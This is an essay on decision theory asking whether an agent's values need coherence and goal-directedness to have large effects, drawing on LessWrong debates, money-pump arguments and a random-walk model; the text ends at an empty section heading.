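# Whether an agent must be coherent and goal-directed for its values to have large effects on the world

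## What is being asked, and where does the holy madman come from?

Many people act on their values only some of the time. Decision theory, the formal study of how to choose, deals mostly with agents whose preferences are consistent and who always act on them. Philosophers and theorists of agency disagree about how closely real people resemble such agents, and about whether they should try to. Part of that disagreement is whether the values of an inconsistent or half-hearted agent can change the world a great deal, or whether that takes someone who pursues consistent goals with full effort. Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of agents, and Vladimir Nesov, a long-standing contributor to the online forum LessWrong, touched on this question there in a short exchange about what Demski called the "holy madman".

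Ruth and Paul earn the same salary and agree that few things matter more than preventing deaths from malaria. Ruth gives away everything she doesn't need to keep working, and checks each year which charity does most with the money. Paul gives when an appeal moves him, sometimes to a malaria charity and sometimes to a local theatre, and in many months he forgets. Whose values change the world more?

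Ruth's giving probably has the larger effect, but how much larger is less obvious. *Drowning children are rare*, an essay critical of such estimates, reports a claim by the Centre for Effective Altruism that someone on a typical American income can save dozens of lives by giving 10 per cent of it, over a lifetime, to the Against Malaria Foundation. If that were right, and if lives saved rose in proportion to money given, a donor who gave only 1 per cent would still save a few people. (GiveWell, the charity evaluator whose analysis lies behind the claim, warns readers not to take its expected-value calculations literally.) Paul's bigger handicap may be that he scatters his donations. Berg (2023) observes that effective altruists, who belong to a movement for doing as much good as possible with the resources at hand, have a clear standard, which is to give wherever the money does the most good.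 Their donations therefore go to just a few organisations. Paul has no such standard. But if Ruth has picked a useless charity, her consistency does no good.

### Agents, values and the swap test

An agent is a system that chooses its actions for the results it expects from them. Agency comes in degrees, and people treat one another accordingly. *To what degree do you model people as agents?* describes its writer's habit of blaming people for broken promises almost in proportion to how much they seem like agents. When someone seems more like a "complex system", the writer asks what made the promise hard to keep instead of blaming them.

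Goal-directed action aims at a particular state of the world and adjusts when circumstances change. A traveller who finds the train cancelled and takes a bus to the same town is goal-directed. An agent is coherent to the extent that its preferences and choices fit a single ranking of outcomes. An agent can pursue each of its aims skilfully and still be incoherent if the aims undo one another, as when a man works overtime to save for a house and then gambles the pay away.

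Theorists usually express the ideal with a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes. For each available action, an expected utility maximiser multiplies the score of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then picks the action with the highest total. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to milk and milk to tea has no such function. A trader could in principle exploit these circular preferences with a money pump, a series of trades that the person finds acceptable one by one but that leaves them worse off for certain.

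Values are whatever an agent would count as making the world better or worse, whether or not the agent acts accordingly. The last clause is open to dispute. One reader of Demski's post suggested that people only pretend to hold the values they profess, that their real values are unconscious, and that the conflict they feel between the two is play-acting or an attempt to keep up the pretence. Demski found this fairly plausible. If it were true of everyone, the question about incoherent agents would mostly disappear, because values that people professed but neglected would not be their values. But it is probably not true of everyone. A smoker who pays for treatment, throws away the cigarettes and later relapses has done too much to have been only pretending to want to quit.

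The influence of an agent's values is how different the world would be if the agent had held other values. The swap test measures this by replacing the agent's values v with other values v′, keeping its abilities, position and degree of coherence the same, and comparing the resulting worlds, W(v) and W(v′). If Ruth's concern about malaria were replaced with a love of opera, nearly all her giving would go to an opera house instead, year after year. The same swap in Paul would redirect a few payments a year.

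Whoever applies the test must choose the substitute values v′ and a way to measure the difference between the resulting worlds. Values opposite to Ruth's would make a larger difference than values close to them, so a fair comparison of Ruth with Paul gives both the same v′. The choice of measure matters because two worlds can differ in a billion grains of sand without anyone caring. When the question is whether an agent's values achieve anything by the agent's own standards, the natural measure is the agent's own scale, U(W(v)) − U(W(v′)), where U is the score that the original values give to a world. An incoherent agent may have no single U, and then the comparison needs an outside scale or a rough judgement.

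The swap test separates the influence of an agent's values from the agent's other effects. A camper who fails to put out a fire may burn down a forest, but so may an equally careless camper with quite different ideals. A clerk who stamps ten thousand permits under a rule that leaves no discretion changes ten thousand lives, and would have changed them in the same way if he had held different values. Both have large effects that depend very little on their values. The test also doesn't require coherence, so whether influence depends on coherence remains an empirical question about agents and their surroundings.

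Moral weight is also distinct from influence. A newborn child has almost no influence by the swap test, yet its interests count for a great deal. A dictator's values may have enormous influence even if they deserve no deference from anyone. So "an incoherent agent's values matter little" could mean that the world would look much the same without those values, which is a causal claim, or that others need not take them into account, which is a moral one. Evidence for the causal claim does not support the moral one.

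### Demski's spectrum

Demski's post began with a printed collection of essays by Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist behind the blog *Slate Star Codex*. Reading it, Demski recalled telling a LessWrong meetup that Alexander "could never be a cult leader". He had meant this as a criticism, because Alexander wrote like a bemused bystander, without the conviction of some others in the same circle. Some of his listeners agreed but took it as praise. As he read on, Demski noticed that many of the essays address the same worry about how seriously a person can take ideas without going insane. The holy madman in the desert is at one extreme, taking ideas completely seriously and acting on them without reserve. The detached academic is at the other, taking an intellectual interest in philosophy but not applying it to life.

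He traced the contrast to Alexander's essay *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (2014), which opens with a passage from the philosopher John Perry. Heraclitus taught that nobody can step into the same river twice. Perry imagines that Heraclitus buys an ox and another man claims it, arguing that it has changed since the sale and is no longer the same ox. Heraclitus, Perry says, would quickly find a weaker notion of identity that was good enough for property. Alexander then describes two honest ways of living with the doctrine. Heraclitus could follow it fully, owning nothing and giving no thought to tomorrow, since no lasting self will be there to enjoy it. Or he could mostly set it aside, go about his affairs, and draw some calm from the thought that his achievements will not last. Alexander respects both approaches, but objects to a Heraclitus who invokes the doctrine only when he wants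 to take other people's cows.

Alexander objects to people applying principles selectively. The madman and the academic are equally consistent in this respect, since the madman always applies his principles and the academic never does. But they differ greatly on the swap test. If the mad Heraclitus had a different philosophy, his whole life would change, while the academic would go on lecturing, farming and paying his debts much as before. Consistency in how someone applies principles is therefore not enough to give those principles influence. The madman's influence comes from a combination of coherence, goal-directedness and full effort, and the contrast with the academic doesn't show which of them is responsible.

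Alexander does not ask his readers to adopt either extreme. In *Infinite Debt*, which Demski also discusses, Alexander praises Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10 per cent of their income to charity. According to *Drowning children are rare*, Alexander in effect presents the pledge as a negotiated compromise with the perceived duty to give everything. Demski stresses that a simple rule many people have settled on together also has the merit of leaving each person little room to bend principles in their own favour.

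Demski contrasted this with *Minding Our Way*, a blog by the AI risk researcher Nate Soares, which he associated with a sterner set of ideas. A person who withholds full effort from a project probably does not regard it as a priority, and should either find the least effort that gets the desired result or find out what is preventing full effort. A person who repeatedly fails to act on some "value" is probably mistaken about having it. Someone who is fighting himself should find out what the fight is about and look for terms that satisfy both sides. Demski summarized these ideas in the slogan "if you're not a holy madman, you're not trying". He wrote that he was not pushing either side, and later warned that his "Scott" and "Nate" marked the ends of a spectrum and were not portraits of the two men.

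His main example, from the discussion under the post, is an altruist who is 99.9 per cent sure of utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. This principle has alarming implications, including that murder is right whenever it does more good than harm. At Alexander's end of the spectrum, the altruist may accept the principle in theory, refuse to murder anybody, and give 10 per cent. At Soares's end, someone who claims to be 99.9 per cent sure of a cause but gives it only 10 per cent is either less sure than he says or making a plain mistake.

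Simple arithmetic shows why the altruist looks odd to a decision theorist. Suppose that a further donation does an amount of good B if utilitarianism is right and an amount of harm C if it is wrong. An expected utility maximiser who is 99.9 per cent confident in utilitarianism keeps the money only if 0.001 × C is greater than 0.999 × B, meaning that C is more than 999 times B. Hardly anyone who stops giving at 10 per cent thinks the possible harm from giving an eleventh per cent is that much larger than the possible good. (This calculation assumes that the stakes under rival moral views fit on one scale, which philosophers dispute.) Demski's diagnosis was that beliefs are "for" decision-making, and that people who insulate their actions from their beliefs are probably acting on other, hidden beliefs. On this view, an agent can reasonably be unsure of its principles, but it makes little sense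 for it to be sure of them and unsure whether to apply them.

The 10 per cent altruist has more ways out than Demski's dilemma suggests. One is to admit that he cares more about himself than about others. *How Much Should You Give?* concedes that a strict utilitarian could not stop at a tithe, because stopping there means valuing one's own happiness above other people's. The donor who wrote it is not willing to go that far, so he does as much good as he can for the level of personal suffering he will accept. A utility function that gives extra weight to its owner can describe such a person. He is coherent and partly selfish, and he would be incoherent only if he went on calling himself a strict utilitarian. A modest donation is therefore weak evidence of muddled preferences.

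Another way out is to argue that the tithe does more good than a harsher rule would, because miserable altruists put others off. A reader suggested to Demski that Alexander probably had this worry. Demski agreed that someone could make the argument but denied that *Infinite Debt* makes it. He read the essay as saying that people need not always do whatever produces the most good.

A more searching objection came from a reader who compared ethics with engineering. Nobody designs an aeroplane from quantum field theory, because the calculation would never end, even though the theory isn't wrong. The reader argued that a person could likewise be certain of some deep principles and still do better to live by approximations, pausing when a case looks strange. Demski replied by distinguishing two kinds of principle and arguing that neither warrants complete confidence. The principles people actually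 decide by are often mistaken. People are uncertain now about the principles they would reach after a lifetime of reflection and conversation, and would probably remain a little uncertain even after finding them. He also limited his claim to principles that people can put into words, and allowed that the fault might lie with classical decision theory rather than with Alexander.

The objection still has some force after that reply. The reader added that even perfect principles would take into account the effort of thinking, so an agent who followed them would often use simple rules. If so, behavior that looks inconsistent from the outside may come from one consistent policy for a limited mind. An observer can't tell from the number of Paul's lapses alone whether he is incoherent or saving effort, though "he forgets" suggests he isn't following a policy.

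Demski also tried out a picture in which a person is not one agent to begin with. The ideals someone has absorbed control much of when that person feels good or bad, while the biological organism has more control over what the person does. The ideals mistake themselves for the whole person, so they are puzzled when the body does not obey, and they increase the guilt. Alexander's advice in this picture is to set a sensible threshold for guilt. Soares's is to treat guilt as a sign of internal conflict and to negotiate better and better agreements between the parts until they behave like a unified agent. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who posts as ricraz, describes a similar process more generally in *ricraz's Shortform*. Ordinary moral motives, such as caring about other people's welfare, can combine into a highly consequentialist part of the mind, one that judges acts by their results. He thinks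 the most interesting question about such bundles of motives is how rational agents emerge from them. On either account, the madman and the muddler are stages of the same process, and an agent can be at any point in it.

### Nesov's reply

Nesov questioned the premise that people should aim to be agents. He wrote that agents are means of arranging the world to accord with values, and are not optimised for being the valuable things in it. A holy madman therefore has a problem of work-life balance, being "an instrument of their values rather than an incarnation of them". On this description, Ruth may save a great many lives while her own has little of what she wants people's lives to contain. Paul, who spends the evening at the theatre, is a small part of the good that they both want more of.

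Nesov's point is about the value that a person's life contains, as opposed to the value that the person brings about elsewhere. It does not challenge the madman's influence. If anything, Nesov grants that influence, since a good instrument has large effects on the world.

One commenter objected that Nesov's agents have simpler utility functions than people do. People care about their own well-being, so a fully specified utility function would include it, and a rational agent with that function would not accept a bad work-life balance if other options offered a similar return. This is a fair objection to any madman who has forgotten to count his own well-being. It is weaker when the returns are not similar, such as when each hour spent playing chess means that someone goes without a mosquito net.

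Nesov's follow-up considered what happens as agency gets stronger. He wrote that the nice things about people are skills and virtues, parts of a design that "might get washed away by stronger optimization". An agent gets rid of people, truths or games of chess if they turn out to be neither useful nor valuable, whereas people might take a different attitude. A person may play chess for forty years without asking whether it is useful or valuable, but an agent that optimises hard enough asks that about everything. Nesov added that he was partly trying to make sense of corrigibility, the disposition of an AI system to let people correct it.

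How much this worries someone depends on how well the agent's working values match what is really worth keeping. An agent that correctly counts chess as valuable keeps it. If an agent's values leave something out, pursuing them wholeheartedly may remove that thing altogether, while pursuing them half-heartedly does it limited damage. Demski's post had already touched on the risk of incomplete values when it mentioned Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops tracking what it stood for once people aim at it. He remarked there that any values a person can spell out are probably not quite that person's values.

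### The holy madman's case

Demski answered with two responses that "the holy-madman type" could give, without endorsing them. To turn them into an argument that coherence is worth its downsides, we need to add a premise that neither man states. Together, the premises are as follows.

1. Incoherent agents may have values, but those values matter little in practice, because they have little influence.
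2. Truth and the pursuit of coherent goals are themselves among the things people value.
3. Most expected value lies in the rest of the world, outside the agent's own life.

Premise 1 is unstated. Without it, even if an admirer of the madman showed that the value lies in the wider world and that coherent lives are pleasant, Paul could still reply that he affects the wider world about as much as Ruth does.

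Demski supported premise 2 with two observations. Human values include truth, which requires coherent thought, and people especially enjoy fictional heroes who pursue coherent goals. He inferred that the instrument and the incarnation differ little in the present world, so people who become more like agents lose at most a little of what makes a life valuable, and perhaps they gain. The observation about fiction is shaky, because *Compelling villains and coherent values* reports nearly the reverse pattern: the coldly determined Thanos faces a divided team of Avengers, and audiences like a little moral confusion in a protagonist.

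Along with premise 3, Demski offered an explanation of why coherent agents exist. They result when deciding what to do can be separated from doing it, which is possible because most of the expected utility lies elsewhere. When nearly everything at stake is outside the chooser, the experience of choosing hardly matters, so the chooser can treat the decision as a calculation and then carry out the answer. But when much of the value lies in the chooser's own life, deliberation is part of that life, and doing it coldly or anxiously already affects the value at stake. Demski's example was an effective altruist who worries about cosmic waste, the value lost while the universe's resources go unused, and who would probably find the quality of one human life negligible in comparison.

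Let I be the value in the agent's own life and E the value of the agent's effects on everything else. Becoming more coherent is worthwhile if the gain in E exceeds the loss in I. Under premise 1, an incoherent agent achieves little of what a coherent one could, so the gain in E is large. Under premise 2, the loss in I is small or even negative. Premise 3 is meant to ensure that E outweighs I, but the comparison depends on how much value the agent can change, which may be a tiny part of all the value there is.

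Demski anticipated that functional decision theory (FDT) could make I larger. Under FDT, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure is run. If a thousand people decide how to live by the same reasoning as Ruth, then under FDT her decision to live as an instrument determines how a thousand people live, and the loss is a thousand times I. Demski answered that the lives of all similar agents together could still be negligible compared with the rest of the world. But those thousand people also affect the world, so FDT makes E larger too. How much each grows depends on how many agents reason alike, and on whether someone as unsteady as Paul shares a decision procedure with anybody.

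## Does an agent with inconsistent preferences have to lose?

The money pump is the best-known theoretical reason to believe premise 1 of the holy madman's case, that incoherent agents have little influence. If a trader can repeatedly get an agent with circular preferences to pay for nothing, the agent will eventually have nothing left to spend on its values.

### A pump that costs three dollars

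Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 for any swap to something it prefers. It starts with A. A trader offers it C in exchange for A, and it pays $1. The trader then offers B for C and finally A for B, collecting $1 each time. After three trades the agent has A again and is $3 poorer. Its preferences haven't changed, so the trader can repeat the cycle and collect another $3 each time.

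*Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, shows how a sensible person could arrive at such preferences. An academic in 1955 is choosing between a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. When the salaries differ by only $500, he goes by prestige, so he prefers full to associate and associate to assistant. A difference of $1,000 outweighs the prestige, so he prefers assistant to full. A corrupt dean charges him $20 for each change of contract, and after three changes he has paid $60 and is back on his original contract. Preferences about sugar in coffee can follow the same pattern. Someone who can't taste the difference that one lump makes prefers one lump to two and two to three, for the sake of their health. But they can taste the difference between one lump and three, and because they like their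 coffee sweet, they prefer three to one.

A money pump moves influence from the incoherent agent to whoever operates the pump, because the agent could have spent the money on something else. Suppose Paul sets aside $300 a year for good causes and a pump takes all of it. If he had loved opera instead of caring about malaria, the pump would have taken the opera money, since the swap test keeps his degree of coherence the same. The two worlds would be nearly identical. In both, the trader has $300 more, and the trader's values determine what it buys.

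Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, builds a general case for coherence from examples of this kind in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). His case uses the idea of a dominated strategy, which leaves the agent worse off than an available alternative in at least one respect it cares about and better off in none. In his first example, someone pays a penny to swap a slice of mushroom pizza for pineapple, then swaps for onion and back to mushroom for free. Keeping the first slice would have saved the penny. Yudkowsky points out that the example doesn't show which topping to prefer. Three toppings have six possible strict rankings, and following any of them would have prevented the loss.

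An agent with circular preferences can lose money even if nobody knows about those preferences or tries to exploit them. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* repeats an example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, about a person who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland. This person will waste a lot of money on taxis between the three cities.

Yudkowsky's hospital example is more important for the question of influence because it involves no circle of trades. Robert runs a hospital with a budget of $100 million and cares only about how many lives he saves. He can buy a dialysis machine for $100,000, which will save three lives, or a liver transplant for $1 million, which will save one. If he buys the transplant and turns down ten dialysis machines, he saves one person with money that could have saved thirty. More generally, if no single price per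 life fits all of Robert's decisions, he could save more people by moving money around. Yudkowsky makes an exception for purchases too large for the remaining budget. Robert doesn't need to have a price in mind. He may find the idea of pricing a life repugnant, and just rearrange his spending until he can't see how to save anybody else.

Robert might also care more about some lives than others. He could coherently count one ten-year-old as equal to five seventy-year-olds, as long as he uses that exchange rate in every decision. Yudkowsky shows why with an example about trading fruit. Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then trades one orange for 2 apples and another for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, which is three apples fewer than she started with, however much she likes oranges. She lost them because she bought oranges at four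 apples each and sold them at two and three.

The same reasoning applies to beliefs. Yudkowsky imagines someone who thinks a coin has a 60 per cent chance of landing heads and a 70 per cent chance of landing tails. If this person pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 on heads and 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 on tails, they spend $1.30 and collect $1 however the coin lands. Philosophers call a set of bets with a guaranteed loss a Dutch book.

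Yudkowsky sees these examples as illustrating a large family of "coherence theorems" that all lead to expected utility. He argues that an agent that avoids dominated strategies must act as if it assigned consistent scores to outcomes and weighted them by probability. He concedes that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation in complicated problems.

### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

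The most famous theorem about expected utility comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which assign a probability to each possible outcome. The theorem starts from four axioms.

- **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
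- **Independence.** Mixing the same third option into two lotteries doesn't change which one the agent prefers. Someone who prefers tea to coffee also prefers a coin toss between tea and milk to a coin toss between coffee and milk.
- **Continuity.** If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers some gamble between X and Z to Y, as long as X is likely enough, and prefers Y to some other gamble in which Z is likely enough. No outcome is so terrible that the agent would refuse even the smallest chance of it.

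Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function represents them. This means that the agent likes X at least as much as Y exactly when X's expected utility is at least as high as Y's. Only the relative sizes of the utilities matter, so doubling them all or adding a million to each doesn't change the agent's choices.

According to the philosopher Elliott Thornley, many writings on AI risk claim that certain theorems show an agent must act like an expected utility maximiser or else be liable to pursue dominated strategies. Thornley argues that there is no such theorem. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects four axioms to a utility function, but it doesn't involve trades or show that an agent who violates an axiom loses anything. Dutch book arguments do establish certain losses, but they constrain an agent's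 degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem, which writers also often cite, does concern dominated policies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied with a small theorem. Suppose an agent can name the amount it would pay to move from any possible world to any other, and it never loses money on a round trip. If it would pay to move from the first world to the second and from the second to the third, it will move from the third back to the first only if someone pays it. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that it only rules out cycles, which is much weaker than showing that the agent maximises expected utility. Shah also acknowledged that his theorem assumes completeness, because the agent can put a price on every move.

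Part of this dispute is about what counts as a "coherence theorem", but Thornley's objection doesn't depend on the definition. To show that an agent with incoherent preferences will lose money, a money-pump argument has to assume something about how the agent chooses. An agent that chooses differently may keep those preferences without losing money.

### Escape by foresight or by resolve

The three-dollar pump works on an agent that treats each offer as if it were the last. Suppose instead that the agent knows all three offers in advance and reasons backwards from the end. It knows it would trade B for A at the third offer, so accepting the second would leave it with A and $3 poorer, while refusing would leave it with C and $1 poorer. It prefers C, so it would refuse the second offer. It therefore accepts only the first offer, paying $1 for C, which it prefers to A even at that price.

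Gustafsson grants that foresight defeats the standard pump, but he has designed one that it doesn't defeat. The agent holds A, and the trader first offers to let it keep A for $1. If it refuses, the trader offers B for A, and if it refuses again, C for A. Accepting any offer ends the series. The agent again reasons backwards. It would take C at the last offer, so the second offer is really a choice between B and C, and it would take B. The first offer is therefore a choice between B and A less a dollar. The agent prefers A to B by more than a dollar, so it pays, even though it could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers. With a longer series, the payment can exceed $1 million, provided that adding a small sum of money to every option doesn't change the agent's preferences.

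Gustafsson argues that this pump works even against an agent that doesn't trust its own choices after a mistake, and so can't predict what it would do at later offers. The argument only requires the agent to remain rational, and to trust itself, at points it can reach without first making an irrational choice. If a rational agent could reach the last offer, it would take C there. That makes refusing the second offer irrational, and the same reasoning then applies to the first.

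A resolute agent avoids the pump by deciding at the start to refuse all three offers and sticking to that decision. When the third offer arrives, it has to keep A even though it prefers C and no more offers will follow. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational because of a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability, which says that the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach.

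Whether resolve is rational doesn't matter much for influence, though, because an agent that irrationally sticks to its plan still has its dollar. People who notice that they are paying to end up where they started usually stop, and few work out a new ranking of outcomes first. A rule such as "never pay to get back what I had" protects someone even if their preferences are still circular. But the rule only helps an agent steady enough to follow it, and Paul, who forgets his donations, might forget the rule too.

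Gustafsson considers a set of preferences irrational if there is any possible situation, however far-fetched, in which it would force an agent to pay knowingly for something they could have had for free. He doesn't assume that anyone is likely to encounter a money pump, and he doesn't aim to show that consistent preferences are useful. On his view, the academic is irrational even if he never meets a corrupt dean and so never loses the $60. Premise 1 is about the actual world, so the number of corrupt deans and the size of their bribes matter a great deal to it.

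Some preferences that look circular also turn out to be consistent. Gustafsson discusses a person who would rather stay at home than visit Rome, rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, and rather go mountaineering than stay at home. The explanation might be that staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering. Staying at home as a coward and staying at home without shame are then different outcomes, and the preferences fit a single ranking. An observer who recorded only the destinations would call this person incoherent, but a trader who tried to exploit the apparent circle would fail.

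If every difference between situations counted, however, nobody could be incoherent. The victim of a money pump could always claim to dislike "paying for A when I could have kept it for free" more than simply paying for A. Gustafsson therefore treats two outcomes as different only when it is rational to care about the difference. On his view, it can be rational to care about cowardice, but not about the mere fact that another option was once available.

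### Preferences with gaps

Many people have no settled preference between very different goods. In one of Thornley's examples, someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may not prefer either, and yet not be indifferent between them. If a person is indifferent between two envelopes containing $10 each, adding a dollar to one makes them prefer it, but adding a dollar to the egg may still not make someone prefer it to the album. Philosophers call this a preferential gap. Preferences with gaps violate completeness, so no utility function represents them in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense.

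A trader can try to exploit the gap. The owner of the egg swaps it for the album, having no preference against doing so. The trader then offers the egg back for the album plus a dollar. The owner has no preference against this trade either and may agree, which means paying a dollar for an egg they already had. But the owner's preferences don't require them to accept either trade. Gustafsson calls such a pump "non-forcing" and admits that it is a poor way to exploit someone, because the trader may end up having only swapped an album for an egg. He still counts the owner as irrational if both trades go through, and he develops this into an argument that rational preferences have no gaps.

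Thornley proposes that an agent should never choose anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. The owner who gave up the egg may keep the album or take some third thing, but won't pay a dollar to get the egg back. Thornley argues that this policy protects an agent from every money pump that exploits gaps. If the agent knows what offers are coming and can reason backwards, the policy also never makes it act against a preference. The cruder policy of trading only for something strictly better also stops the pump, but it misses opportunities. For example, if the trader would later have returned the egg with an extra dollar, an owner who refused the first swap never gets the dollar.

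Gustafsson objected to Thornley's policy, arguing that once the egg is gone, the owner has no reason to refuse a slightly worse egg because of it. He added that the threat of money pumps can't by itself justify the policy, since an agent could avoid them just as well by filling the gaps in its preferences. Thornley replied that he was asking what capable agents will do, not what rationality requires, and that if they can follow the policy, they may well keep their gaps.

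Thornley's argument is stronger on the question of influence, since an agent that follows his policy keeps its resources even if Gustafsson objects to its reasons. Filling gaps in the agent's preferences also carries a risk. The agent would have to compare eggs with albums and albums with everything else, and if it did this carelessly, it could make its preferences circular where they had only been incomplete. Thornley's policy does require a good memory. And the more options an agent has turned down, the more its later choices may resemble those of an agent with complete preferences, though Thornley expects this to happen slowly, if at all.

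### Coherence without goals

The holy madman's admirer also needs coherence to give an agent some influence over the world, but Shah has argued that coherence alone doesn't do this. For any behavior, we can define a utility function that gives the agent 1 point whenever it does what it in fact does in its exact situation, including the whole history of the world so far, and 0 points otherwise. The agent maximizes this function perfectly. Even a robot that twitches at random on the floor is an expected utility maximizer by this definition, though it isn't pursuing anything.

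*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but holds that it overlooks an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behavior. Katja Grace makes a similar reply in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). She agrees that coherence doesn't logically rule out any behavior, but thinks the useful question is whether it makes some behavior more likely.

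Grace's main argument is that an agent can look coherent from outside while its preferences conflict. She imagines two couples in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay there, while in the other car one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The second car will probably drive off once its passengers settle their argument. She expects something similar of an agent with conflicting preferences, if it can notice the conflict and do something about it.

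She also describes an assistant program that arranges a gym membership for its user. It agrees to pay $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 plan that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for less than the original $5 plan provided. If the program wants the user to have both a good membership and money, but weighs the two differently from one decision to the next, it has a reason to change by its own standards, and its makers have a reason to change it. Someone determined to excuse the program could suppose instead that it wanted this exact sequence of purchases.

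Grace thinks agents could become more coherent in three ways. They may reform themselves, the people or processes that produce agents may favour coherent ones, and coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones. She expects reformed agents to resemble their earlier selves, with fewer conflicts. An agent that would trade anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one will probably settle on a rate of about twelve. It is very unlikely to become strongly attached to one particular sequence of trades, and so to turn into Shah's robot. Grace thinks coherence will usually make an agent better at pursuing goals, because an agent with a settled rate wastes less.

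This is a reasonable answer to Shah, but it gives premise 1 only modest support. The pressure Grace describes depends on waste that the agent, its makers or its competitors can detect and cheaply correct. She says that nobody knows how strong it is, and she notes that hundreds of thousands of years haven't made humans coherent. People are stubborn about the Allais paradox, for instance, a pair of choices between gambles in which many give answers that violate independence. If incoherence were ruinous in ordinary life, one would expect evolution, or bankruptcy, to have done more about it. (Grace allows that other forces may have pushed the opposite way, since hypocrisy can be useful to social animals.)

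### How much a pump can take

Premise 1 is true only if incoherent agents lose nearly everything. If circular trades take a share f of an agent's resources R, the agent's values still direct the remaining (1 − f) × R. Someone who loses 5 per cent of their income to bad swaps and needless upgrades still has 95 per cent, and if they spend it as they intend, their influence, as measured by the swap test, is only slightly reduced. An agent's influence falls to almost nothing only if f is close to 1. That requires a pump that runs for a long time or takes a great deal per round, and an agent that never notices or never stops.

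A trading program with a circular set of prices could lose a fortune before anyone switched it off, because it accepts offers quickly and other traders would profit from finding the error. Wealth probably increases the danger, since exploiting a rich agent is worth more effort. The risk also depends on what the inconsistent preferences are about. An agent loses a lot of money if its preferences are circular among things it buys and sells every day, but a person with circular preferences among three careers may never lose anything by them if they choose one career and stay in it.

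Paul's giving doesn't contain a circle. He pays a malaria charity in March and a theatre in April, and no sequence of offers based on that pattern has to leave him with less of both. If he has a preferential gap between the two causes, there may be no ranking by which his April gift was a mistake. But he told Ruth that few things matter more than preventing deaths from malaria. If he meant it, the money he gave the theatre could have done more by his own standards. Like Robert with his transplant and his dialysis machines, he then got less of what he most wanted for some of his money, even though nobody took anything from him.

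## How much effect is lost when an agent's efforts pull in different directions?

Paul's gift to the theatre did nothing to prevent malaria, but it didn't undo his earlier gift to the malaria charity either. In a worse case, an agent's later efforts cancel his earlier ones, even though no trader has exploited him. Suppose Paul pays for mosquito nets in March. In April, out of loyalty to an old friend, he gives to a campaign against distributing them. If the two payments are equally effective, the villagers have no more nets than if he had kept his money.

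A simple model shows how much influence an agent loses in this way. The agent takes T steps along a line. Each step takes it one unit towards its goal with probability p and one unit away otherwise, and no step affects any other. The average gain per step is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, so the agent can expect to end up T(2p − 1) units closer to its goal. Chance will make the actual distance larger or smaller. The standard deviation, which measures the typical size of that variation, is 2√(Tp(1 − p)). For 10,000 steps, the formulas give these results:

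| Probability of a step towards the goal (p) | Expected distance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 8,000 | 60 |
| 0.55 | 1,000 | about 100 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 100 |

The agent with p = 0.55 works against itself 45 per cent of the time but still gets a tenth as far as an agent that never does. If we give it the opposite goal, as in the swap test, it ends up about 1,000 units away in the other direction. Its values therefore make a difference of about 2,000 units, and chance rarely moves either result by more than 200.

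The agent with p = 0.5 has no consistency, but on average it still finishes about 80 units from where it started, on one side or the other. The opposite goal would give it exactly the same chances of finishing in each place. Its values therefore have no influence on where it finishes, just as the camper's ideals have no influence on whether his carelessness burns down a forest.

The effect of a slight consistency in direction becomes clear only after many steps. The expected distance grows in proportion to the number of steps, T, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of T. After 100 steps, the agent with p = 0.55 will on average be 10 units ahead, with a standard deviation of about 10, and it has about a 13 per cent chance of being behind where it started. Someone watching could hardly tell it from an agent that moves at random. After 10,000 steps, only a deviation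 ten times the typical size would put it back at the start.

So the model supports premise 1 of the holy madman's case, that incoherent agents have little influence, only for agents very close to p = 0.5. It also understates the effect of Paul's actual giving. Money for a theatre is a step sideways, which doesn't take him any further from preventing malaria. If every step that misses the goal goes sideways, the expected distance is Tp, and an agent with p = 0.5 covers 5,000 units instead of none.

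The model understates how much outcomes can vary, because it treats lapses as independent when people often lapse for months at a time. If an agent with p = 0.55 chooses a direction only once every 100 steps and keeps to it until the next choice, its expected distance is still 1,000 units, but the standard deviation rises from about 100 to about 1,000. The agent then has a fair chance of finishing on the wrong side of where it began.

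Consistency over time matters little when a decision is made only once and can't be reversed. Paul might leave his house to the malaria charity in his will. If he cares about malaria on the day he signs it, and never changes it, the charity gets the whole house, even if he forgot many of his monthly payments. If he had loved opera instead, an opera house would have got it. But a mistake in such a decision can't be corrected later. With p = 0.55, an agent facing a single choice between two outcomes picks the one it favours 55 per cent of the time, and would pick that same outcome 45 per cent of the time if it had the opposite values. Its values therefore shift the probability by ten percentage points, which may be a great deal of influence if the choice is whether to start a war.

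### The hot mess conjecture

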